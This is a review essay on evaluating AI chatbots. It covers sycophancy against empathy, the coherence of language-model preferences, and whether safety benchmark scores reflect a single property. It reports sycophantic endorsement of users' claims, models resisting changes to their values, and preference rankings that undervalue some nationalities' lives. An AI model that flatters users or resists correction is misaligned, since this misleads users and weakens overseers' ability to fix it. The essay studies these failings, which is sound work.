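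Endorsing is easy to mistake for attunement because the two share many features. "You're right, she obviously never cared" is specific to this user's sister and this funeral. It accepts the user's feelings and probably makes her feel understood, since the chatbot agrees with her completely. But it also states a guess about the sister's motives as fact, and the user may act on that guess.

Ordinary readers often miss endorsing. When Chi and colleagues showed 94 people a selection of the replies, they spotted, by majority vote, 18 of the 30 cases (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). These results are weaker evidence of a blind spot specific to endorsing than the paper's title suggests. The same readers found only 67% of the reframing, and with 30 cases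 the true figure for endorsing could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also agreed less about endorsing than about the other two categories, so some of the difficulty may lie in the definition. Comparing the two roles' average ratings is also a weak test, because in the full set of replies they differed on endorsing by only about 0.3 standard deviations. The study didn't follow any users, so it can't show that endorsing harmed anyone.

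Raters see some empathy in agreement. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to read and rate conversations with chatbots. In two samples of about 290 people, ratings of uncritical agreement correlated at 0.34 with ratings of empathy. Obsequiousness, which covers flattery and eagerness to please, was unrelated to empathy and correlated with lower trust. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust, so readers may be more likely to distrust flattery than agreement.

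However, the scale's three questions about agreement cover whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed, or questioned assumptions, but not whether the user was right. A chatbot that supports someone whose employer really did cheat them would therefore look sycophantic, although Chi and colleagues accept that endorsing can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors can't solve this problem, because the same behaviour can be good support in one case and sycophancy in another, and researchers must first say where the boundary lies. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes empathy, which involves grasping the other person's perspective, from AI sycophancy, whose defining feature is that it aims to please. This distinction is reasonable, but evaluators can seldom tell from a single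 reply which of the two produced it.

### Telling them apart

A comparison can reveal more. The team could write two versions of the message about the funeral. In the first, the sister gave no reason for staying away and hadn't visited their father for years. In the second, the user mentions in passing that her sister was in hospital that week. The user is equally hurt in both and makes the same accusation. Two chatbots might respond like this (the figures are invented):

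| | Comforts the user | Agrees, sister gave no reason | Agrees, sister in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Chatbot Y | 95% | 60% | 5% |

A rubric for warmth would score the two chatbots the same, even though Y's agreement depends on the facts and X agrees because the user said it. Someone still has to decide that being in hospital excuses missing a funeral, but Anna and Ben could accept that without settling what attunement is. When nobody knows who is right in a quarrel, the team could give the chatbot each sister's account separately. If it tells each sister that the other is entirely to blame, it is just taking the side of whoever is typing.

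The same replies can test the judge. For the hospital version, the team would give the judge pairs of equally warm replies, one that agrees with the accusation and one that doesn't. If the agreeing reply gets the higher attunement score, the measure rewards sycophancy.

Users' reports suggest that warmth and sycophancy have different effects. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Those who reported more warmth from the chatbot also reported more good outcomes (a correlation of 0.36), and those who reported more sycophancy reported more bad ones (0.39). Respondents rated respectful pushback as slightly more important than warmth. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also valued advice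 that challenged their views.

These people seem to notice sycophancy that the readers in Chi and colleagues' study might have missed, perhaps because they were looking back over many conversations. Someone whose chatbot encouraged her to break with her sister may call the chatbot sycophantic only after she regrets the break. Judging in hindsight would also produce the correlation with bad outcomes, even if the sycophancy did no harm. Asking users about a conversation on the same day and again a month later would help separate these explanations.

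### What therapy research can lend

Psychotherapy researchers have studied empathy for much longer, and their findings give developers some reason to care about attunement. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* summarises meta-analyses in which a therapist's empathy was a moderately strong predictor of how well clients did. In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, callers to a mental health helpline were less distressed at the end of calls in which the counsellor was rated higher for empathy, on two of three scales. The direction of the effect is uncertain, because a caller who is calming down may also make the counsellor sound more empathetic.

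This research also favours asking the person in the conversation to do the rating, as AttuneBench does, over asking onlookers, as *HEART* does. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* reports two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted success better than ratings by therapists or observers. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same consultations correlated at only 0.12, and only the patients' ratings were associated with patients' anxiety and well-being. However, patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the answers about anxiety and well-being, so a cheerful patient may have given high marks to everything.

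Averages may mislead even when the right person does the rating. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* separates two reasons why a young client might report a strong working relationship: the therapist gets on well with clients in general, or this client gets on unusually well with this therapist. A therapist's average rating across clients, which resembles a benchmark score, did not predict whether those clients did well. The individual client's rating did predict a good outcome, though the analysis couldn't separate a good match from a client's habit of rating people highly.

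Therapy research doesn't establish what an attuned reply should say, either. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, found both positive and negative correlations between what therapists said and patients' symptoms. In a role-play study, *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists who focused on emotions rated themselves as more empathic, but their clients didn't rate them significantly higher. This research therefore gives little support to measures that count validating phrases or score how closely a machine's replies resemble a therapist's. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) found strong overlap in meaning between a robot's replies and therapists' replies on similar topics, but similar replies may not have similar effects.

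Whether the link between empathy and recovery holds for software depends on why the link exists. If people benefit from feeling understood, a chatbot might provide that. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an AI companion's attentiveness meant a lot to a user whose late father had been the one person who understood them. If the benefit comes from believing that someone cares, it may not transfer, because participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* felt that chatbots understood and helped them but doubted that the chatbots cared. Incentives also differ. Therapists sometimes challenge their clients and usually hope to finish the treatment, while the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study repeatedly coaxed users to keep talking. If a company trains its chatbot to raise users' ratings of empathy, those ratings may stop predicting recovery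 the way they do for therapists.

The team could test this by randomly giving its users one of three chatbots: a neutral one, one that comforts, and one that comforts and always agrees. It would ask them how attuned the chatbot seemed straight after a conversation, and how they were doing a month later. If the third chatbot got the best ratings but users of the second were doing better a month later, choosing a chatbot by its ratings would mean choosing one that helped people less.

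## What do evaluations of coherence measure?

Researchers can measure coherence by checking whether a model's answers fit together, without having to decide what a good answer is. This makes coherence look easier to measure than attunement, but answers can fit together in several ways, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Fitting a utility function

Much of the recent work responds to a claim that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

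The researchers then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a horse has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time.

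Numbers like these can represent preferences only if the preferences are *transitive*. If a model prefers a horse to a kayak and the kayak to $10, it must also prefer the horse to $10. If it prefers the $10, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of numbers can represent them. Answering the three questions by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible sets of answers). In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Utility functions also fitted larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

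Random choice can't explain these results, but a good fit shows less than the word "values" suggests. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can be represented by numbers, whatever produced it. A model that always picked the longer statement, for example, would never produce a cycle. GPT-4o's ranking was less arbitrary than one based on length, since it hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or added typos. But a good fit covers only the items tested. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes this point about a stricter test, in which one stable utility in dollars must reproduce a model's numerical judgments. A model that passed might still fail with new items or differently worded prompts.

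A good fit also does not show that the model will work towards what it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Blind LLM judges preferred the entries written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because entries written after an explicit plea for effort won 76.8% of the time.

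The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But the entries got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so the models didn't ignore consequences altogether. Fitted utilities may also predict open-ended choices better than they predict effort. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

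### A hundred ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) say that coherent values should extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better. With the original, these form a seven-rung ladder. To invent an example, a ladder might run from a lame, bad-tempered horse to a healthy, gentle one.

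After an audit, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every rung with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. For each ladder and comparison outcome, this produces a curve of seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. Someone who prefers a horse to a kayak should also prefer a better horse to the kayak, so a coherent curve should never fall:

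p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Ajayi and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the win rates from the lowest rung to the highest are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. The curve passes because each rate is at least as high as the one before. The second example changes only the fifth rate, from 65% to 48%. The curve still climbs from 10% to 90% overall, but it fails because the fifth rate is two percentage points lower than the fourth. A fall of this size counts as much as a fall from 100% to 0%.

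Each model produces 3,000 curves. The table gives the share that passed for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.4, and a rough estimate of r, the chance of a fall at each step. The estimate assumes that r is the same for all six steps and that falls are independent, so a curve passes with probability (1 − r)⁶.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Falls per step, off | Falls per step, on |
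|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 20% | 9% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 10% | 5% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 14% | 9% |

The average score across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the best, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, scored 80.1%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They also doubt that coherence increases with scale, because Mini scored higher than the larger Standard model, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it.

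Three sizes of one model family are weak evidence about scale, particularly since developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, as the researchers point out. The evidence that reasoning helps is somewhat broader. Of the six models they tested with and without reasoning, five did better with it, while the sixth, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rate of under 1% is smaller than it looks. A fall in a curve can reveal a cycle, as when a model prefers the fourth horse to the kayak, the kayak to the fifth horse, and the fifth horse to the fourth. Each curve contains 21 triples, made up of the kayak and two rungs, that could form a cycle, and a single cycle is enough to fail the whole curve. Opus 4.6 failed about 20% of its curves. If each of those contained one cycle, cycles would make up 0.20 / 21, or about 1%, of the triples.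 A researcher could therefore report the same answers as 80% coherent by counting curves or 99% coherent by counting triples.

### What an indifferent model would score

A low score might mean that a model has no preference among the options. If such a model answered at random, it would fail almost every time, because seven win rates with no ties can come in 7! = 5,040 orders, and only one of them rises throughout. Calling the model incoherent would be misleading, because it has no preferences to contradict each other.

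Ajayi and colleagues' other metrics largely rule this out. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted the closest steadily rising or steadily falling curve to each set of win rates, and it explained 93% of the variation on average. A statistical test found an upward trend in 77.2% of curves. Finally, they predicted held-back choices from a rung's position on the ladder and the identity of the comparison outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the rungs were shuffled. The trend test is the most relevant of the three statistical checks, because a model that consistently preferred worse horses could also score well on the other two.

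So most models respond to the ladders. They might still be indifferent between neighbouring rungs, which the researchers acknowledge may sometimes look the same to a model. Many curves would then fail because of small random dips. The researchers describe a way to count only falls too large to be due to chance, which would have given a fairer headline figure.

An indifferent model's score also depends on how it chooses its answers. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so a model usually gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Most win rates should therefore be close to 0, 0.5 or 1, and ties will be common. If those three values were equally likely at every rung, 36 of the 2,187 possible curves (1.6%) would never fall. But a model that always answers "A" when indifferent would choose the ladder's outcome in exactly half of the trials at every rung, so its curves would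 all be flat and it would score 100%.

Real models sometimes do this. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was option A. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

Flat curves matter most for the top-ranked model. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22.1% passed without a detectable rise. A flat curve can be sensible, since even a lame horse is better than an asteroid hitting the Earth, but it is no evidence that the model's preferences depend on the quality of the horse. Reasoning also made upward trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models (from 82.3% to 70.0% in Mini, for example), so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

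The ladders are another weakness. Opus 4.6 wrote them, which may have helped it to score well. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step changed only the intended property. It found 9 of the 146 original ladders clean at every step and 22 clearly flawed. The results for the other 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers did not exclude those ladders, so at least 91 of the final 100 never clearly passed this check. For example, a livelier horse may be healthier but also harder to ride, and a model that chooses the kayak over it may be responding to the added difficulty.

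### When a small improvement settles nothing

Sometimes a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a choice, even when the chooser has thought carefully. Suppose Maria can't decide between a job near her ageing parents and a job abroad that she would love. The first employer offers another £100 a year, and she still can't decide. If she had thought the jobs exactly equally good, the £100 should have settled it, because whatever is better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. She seems to think that neither job is better and that they aren't equal. Philosophers often call such options *incomparable*.

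Several rungs of a ladder might be incomparable with the same outcome. For example, the rungs might be increasingly strong protections for free speech, and the outcome might be that conservationists save a species of frog. A model forced to choose might pick the fourth rung over saving the frogs, and saving the frogs over the fifth rung, without thinking the fifth rung is worse than the fourth. The curve would still fall, and the model would lose a point for coherence.

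Choosing this way is risky, because a model that swapped the fifth rung for the frogs, and then the frogs for the fourth rung, would end up with something it ranks lower than what it started with. It could avoid this by remembering the first swap, but the ladder test presents each choice in a separate conversation. A fall therefore shows that the model could be led into a bad series of trades, which is a weaker claim than that its values are contradictory.

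Ajayi and colleagues say that the principle behind their test has unusual exceptions, which they tried to screen out by dropping outcomes that couldn't be ordered from worse to better. The rungs of a ladder can then be compared with each other, but they may still not be comparable with the 30 other outcomes. With reasoning on, models passed on 39% of curves about personal freedom, 43% of those about religion, and 89% of those about life and species. We might expect this pattern if incomparable values caused many of the falls. The researchers suggest instead that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. We can't decide between these explanations from this evidence, since it comes from only three ladders on freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion.

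A better test would let models decline to rank two options. A coherent model with gaps in its preferences might choose the frogs over the lowest rungs, decline to choose in the middle, and choose free speech over the frogs at the top, without switching back, whereas an incoherent model would go back and forth. GPT-4o's choice between money and a car could also reflect a gap, though Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference. An offer of $3,100 would be more informative than one of $10,000, because a small increase should make the model prefer the money only if it was indifferent.

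Models might choose neutral answers too often. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models answered questions about their stated preferences with "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2% and 100% of the time when those answers were allowed. This shows how much indifference and context-dependence a forced choice can hide, but evaluators can't learn how a model's values fit together if it answers "depends" to everything.

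### Preferences that change with the task

A model's preferences might also be consistent within one task but change in the next. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that rankings stayed stable despite irrelevant changes such as typos. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes with no stated task, and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

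The overall rankings barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because the list includes nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which almost any task would leave at opposite ends. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The researchers also compared the ratio of two outcomes' utilities across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. That compares the two most extreme contexts, and the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

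Some of the changes would matter to a safety evaluator. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. An evaluator who asked only in the usual way, with no stated task, would have found nothing to worry about.

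It isn't clear that the models' own preferences changed. A speechwriter for two politicians will argue for different things without having incoherent values, and a model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what its readers want. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open. The difference may not matter much, though, to anyone affected by the model's choices.

Measured coherence may also depend on the length of the response. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small open models everyday moral dilemmas and inferred their values both from the action each model chose and from the order in which it presented arguments in a longer answer. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. But the values inferred from answers with five arguments also agreed poorly with those inferred from answers with ten or twenty. A measure this inconsistent can't agree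 closely with any other, so the weak correlation may be due more to the use of argument order as a measure than to the models' values.

### Wrong in the same way every time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else again. They want to know whether an AI that fails will consistently pursue the wrong goal or just behave erratically. So they give a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other:

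Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to an error of 1 − p. Incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is then p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. A model that is almost always wrong therefore has an incoherence close to 0. A model that is right 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, which rises to 0.99 if its accuracy improves to 99%.

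The measure describes only a model's errors. Suppose two models each get 90% of answers right, but the first gets every question wrong a tenth of the time, while the second always fails the same tenth of the questions. The first has an incoherence of 0.9 and the second of 0. If the questions were about whether to obey a safety rule, only the second model would look as if it had a goal of its own.

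Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts by the same model at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate, so harder questions taking longer can't alone explain the result. Telling models to reason more, however, slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on hard ones, though the second result was less clear. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. The commercial models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

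Critics objected to the name "incoherence". In the discussion of *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the definition has little to do with being an incoherent reasoner. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The Hot Mess paper now uses "error-incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this narrower quantity mixes failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

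The same model can therefore be coherent by some definitions and incoherent by others. One model might always pick the longest option. Another might have sensible preferences but adapt them to each reader, and occasionally make random mistakes on factual questions.

| Definition of coherence | Longest-option model | Adaptable model |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function fits its choices in one context | Yes | Yes |
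| It prefers better versions of an outcome | No | Yes |
| Its preferences stay the same across tasks | Yes | No |
| It repeats the same errors | Yes | No |

The first model passes three of the four tests although it doesn't care about any of the outcomes. The second passes only two, but most people would rather use it.

Something similar happened with real models on religion. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models chose between saving groups of people that differed in size and religion, and fitted utilities predicted 98.6% of the held-back choices, the best result of any topic. In the ladder test, religion was among the worst topics. The studies don't contradict each other, because their questions differed and larger numbers of lives are easy to rank. But whether we concluded that models have coherent values about religion would depend on which study we read.

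### Should a model be coherent?

Ajayi and colleagues argue that coherence matters because trust depends on it. If we can't predict from someone's choice in one situation what they will do in a similar one, we can't rely on them or cooperate with them. Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so they need its behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers hope that developers will eventually use scores like theirs to train more coherent models.

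The argument soundly supports predictability, but predictability doesn't require fixed preferences. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, all five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script than on average across the contexts. A developer who knew this could predict the change in the models' preferences.

Coherence can also make bad values more dangerous. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model that applied this exchange rate consistently would harm Americans wherever it made decisions, while a model with erratic preferences might favour them about as often as not. The ladder test wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model can undervalue American lives and still prefer every improvement in them. Ajayi and colleagues accept that trust requires reasonable values as well as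 coherent ones. A developer who trains a model to be coherent before checking its values may only make it act on bad values more reliably.

On the other hand, a consistent fault is easier to find. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate GPT-4o's exchange rates only because its choices were regular enough to fit. An erratic model might pass a safety test by luck and fail later. Coherence therefore helps when someone is looking for bad values and can correct them. Correcting them may get harder as models grow, since the larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study were more opposed to outcomes in which their values changed. But these were stated preferences, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that models would act on them.

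Good values may also conflict. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness may tell one friend a painful truth and spare another in a very similar situation, and may be unable to say exactly where she draws the line. Always putting honesty first would make her more consistent, but she would lose something that matters. Likewise, if the chatbot team trained its chatbot to rank comfort and candour the same way for everyone, the chatbot would be easier to predict but probably less attuned to each user.

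This objection doesn't excuse every inconsistency. If the chatbot is candid with men and comforting with women who send identical messages, the conflict between honesty and kindness doesn't justify the difference. The team would have to check whether the chatbot's answers vary with differences that the team thinks should matter, as with the sister in hospital. That requires a judgement about what should matter, so measuring coherence doesn't avoid the disputes about values that make attunement hard to measure.

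Forced choices are a poor way to make that check. Many people would want a model to refuse to rank lives by religion, and a model that always refused would be entirely predictable. But a test that accepts only "A" or "B" would force it to rank them, and the more consistently it did so, the more coherent it would look.

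## Does one safety score reflect one property?

Most safety benchmarks average a model's results on hundreds of test items into one score. Anyone who reads that score as a measure of one property, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, assumes that this property drives the results on every item. Researchers can test this assumption by looking at which models pass which items, without deciding whether the property is good.

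Here are invented results for two models on the 398 usable items of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Items | Model P refuses | Model Q refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (direct harmful requests) | 190 of 199 | 120 of 199 |
| Contextual (a harmful request inside a longer scenario) | 80 of 99 | 50 of 99 |
| Copyright (requests to reproduce protected text) | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Total | 270 of 398 | 270 of 398 |

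Models P and Q both score 68%, but a single tendency to refuse could not produce both sets of results. If P had the stronger tendency, it should also refuse more of the copyright requests. If their tendencies were equally strong, the two models should score about the same on each kind of request. A difference in difficulty would not explain the results either, because if copyright requests were harder to refuse, they would be harder for Q as well.

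Real models also swap places from one type of question to another. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models whose totals differ by only seven correct answers on 5,761 reasoning questions, although one is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Small swaps can happen by chance, so researchers need a way to tell when a pattern of swaps is too strong for one ability to explain.

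### One ability, many items

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, provides one. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that model i passes item j:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's *ability*, which for HarmBench would be its tendency to refuse. The item's *difficulty*, b_j, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its *discrimination*, a_j, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that point. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, models with abilities of 1 and −1 pass it 73% and 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, they pass it 95% and 5% of the time, so the item separates the two models much better.

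A plain average counts every item equally, while this formula gives more weight to items that discriminate well. Two models with the same number of passes can therefore have different estimated abilities, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. But as long as discriminations are positive, the model with the higher ability is more likely to pass each item, and this does not hold for P and Q.

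To allow for several abilities, researchers give each model a separate θ for each ability and add up the terms a(θ − b). They then check whether the extra abilities improve predictions of results they didn't use to fit the formula.

### The HELM Safety audit

HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks from Stanford University, reports one average score for each model. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single attribute, "harmful refusal", behind the four benchmarks that might measure it. They followed Borsboom and colleagues' principle that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it. Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so they could hardly distinguish between models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, was not saturated.

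The researchers used the results of 81 models. Two LLM judges had scored every reply, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted each formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They did this five times. They compared the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would give 0.693. The last column converts each log-loss L into a typical probability, e^(−L).

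| Abilities assumed | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, with equal discrimination for all items | 0.330 | 72% |
| One, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven (one for each subject, such as cybercrime) | 0.255 | 77% |

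The first row probably reflects a failure of the fitting procedure, although it looks like the strongest evidence against a single attribute. The two-parameter formula includes equal discrimination as a special case, so it should match the results used for fitting at least as well as the equal-discrimination formula does. It matched them much worse, with a log-loss of roughly 0.47 against 0.31, going by the published fit statistics. Stewart and colleagues emphasise the fairer comparison, between 0.322 and 0.258, in which three abilities predicted better in all five rounds.

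One ability is therefore too few to account for these results, but it isn't clear how many are needed. Seven abilities did hardly better than three. When the researchers let the data determine the groupings, any number from two to ten gave a log-loss of about 0.28.

Copyright scores were the least related to the others. When the researchers estimated the three types of item as separate abilities, standard and contextual scores correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics will pass even if it tries to reproduce them.

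The researchers then removed the copyright items and fitted new formulas. Separate abilities for standard and contextual requests still gave better predictions than a single ability, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by about one percentage point. The evidence for separating copyright from the other items is much stronger than the evidence for splitting those items further. Someone who only wanted to predict refusals could drop the copyright items and lose little by using one score for the others.

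### Items that treat developers differently

If harmful refusal were the only thing that affected the results, models with the same tendency to refuse should get similar results, regardless of who built them. School tests are often checked in the same way. If two groups of pupils are equally good at maths but one does worse on a maths question about cricket, the question may be measuring knowledge of cricket. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning*.

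Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the developers only within each band. For each item, they combined the bands into one ratio:

α = Σ(A·D / N) / Σ(B·C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail, C and D are the same counts for Anthropic models, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means no difference. With only one band, if eight of ten OpenAI models and two of five Anthropic models passed, the ratio would be (8 × 3) / (2 × 2) = 6.

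With 398 items, some will differ between developers by chance. To account for this, the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer differences and noted the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than the simulated one in 95% of the sets. Thirteen items qualified when the researchers matched models on overall ability, but only one did when they matched models separately on standard, contextual or copyright ability. Matching by subject left two, both about cybercrime.

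P and Q show how this can happen. They have the same total, so matching on the total would make the copyright items look strongly biased towards Q's developer. Matching on copyright ability would put P and Q in different bands, and the apparent bias would disappear. But this matching would also remove the apparent bias if Q's developer had deliberately trained its models to refuse copyright requests, because the training would raise their copyright ability. Stewart and colleagues accept that their result can't rule out real differences of this kind.

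Some items still appear to differ between the developers under a less strict count. If we judge each item against its own simulated range, 94 of the 398 items differ when models are matched on overall ability, and 50 differ under the narrower matching. Chance alone should produce about 20. However, a developer's models share much of their training, so they may resemble each other more than the simulations allow.

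A flagged item isn't necessarily bad. In an analysis of 42,180 school test items, *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) reports that many of the words associated with group differences came from minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. Removing the copyright items from HarmBench would make its score easier to interpret, but a publisher might care about those items most.

Flagged items can still affect rankings. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five capability benchmarks using the half of the items that differed least between model families such as Llama and Qwen. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of cross-family pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when a random half was used.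 A one-point lead may therefore depend more on which items are included than on a difference between the models.

### Size and training recipes

Even if a single ability had explained HarmBench scores perfectly, it might not have been the ability to refuse harmful requests. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, reading, arithmetic and shoe size all increase with age. A single factor would therefore explain much of the variation in all three, but it would be a mistake to call that factor intelligence.

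For AI models, size could play the part of age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. A model's size, measured by its number of parameters, predicted about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that what looks like general ability is largely a stand-in for size, and proposes a statistical model with two steps:

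ability = w × log(size) + other influences

score = loading × ability + error

A model usually has several abilities, and each has its own w. With this approach, the largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%, and the next two factors accounted for 36% and 14%.

Separating size from ability is a good aim, but the results don't show that Kearns achieved it. Kearns also replaced the straight lines of ordinary factor analysis with S-shaped curves. Without any information about size, the curves gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so they seem to have broken up the dominant factor. The new factors still depend on size, which predicts 55% of the variation in one of them. The new approach made smaller errors on average when predicting unseen tasks, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A simpler check in the same thesis may be more informative. After Kearns subtracted what size predicted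 for each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of what the tasks have in common but leaves much of it unexplained.

None of Kearns's tasks measured safety. A similar problem could arise with safety scores if newer models have had more safety training of every kind, because unrelated behaviours would then improve together.

Training can also create separate factors. If some developers train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted material and others don't, refusing those requests will look like a distinct attribute. If all of them later adopt the same training, this factor may merge with the others. The number of factors therefore depends on which models are tested as well as on the test.

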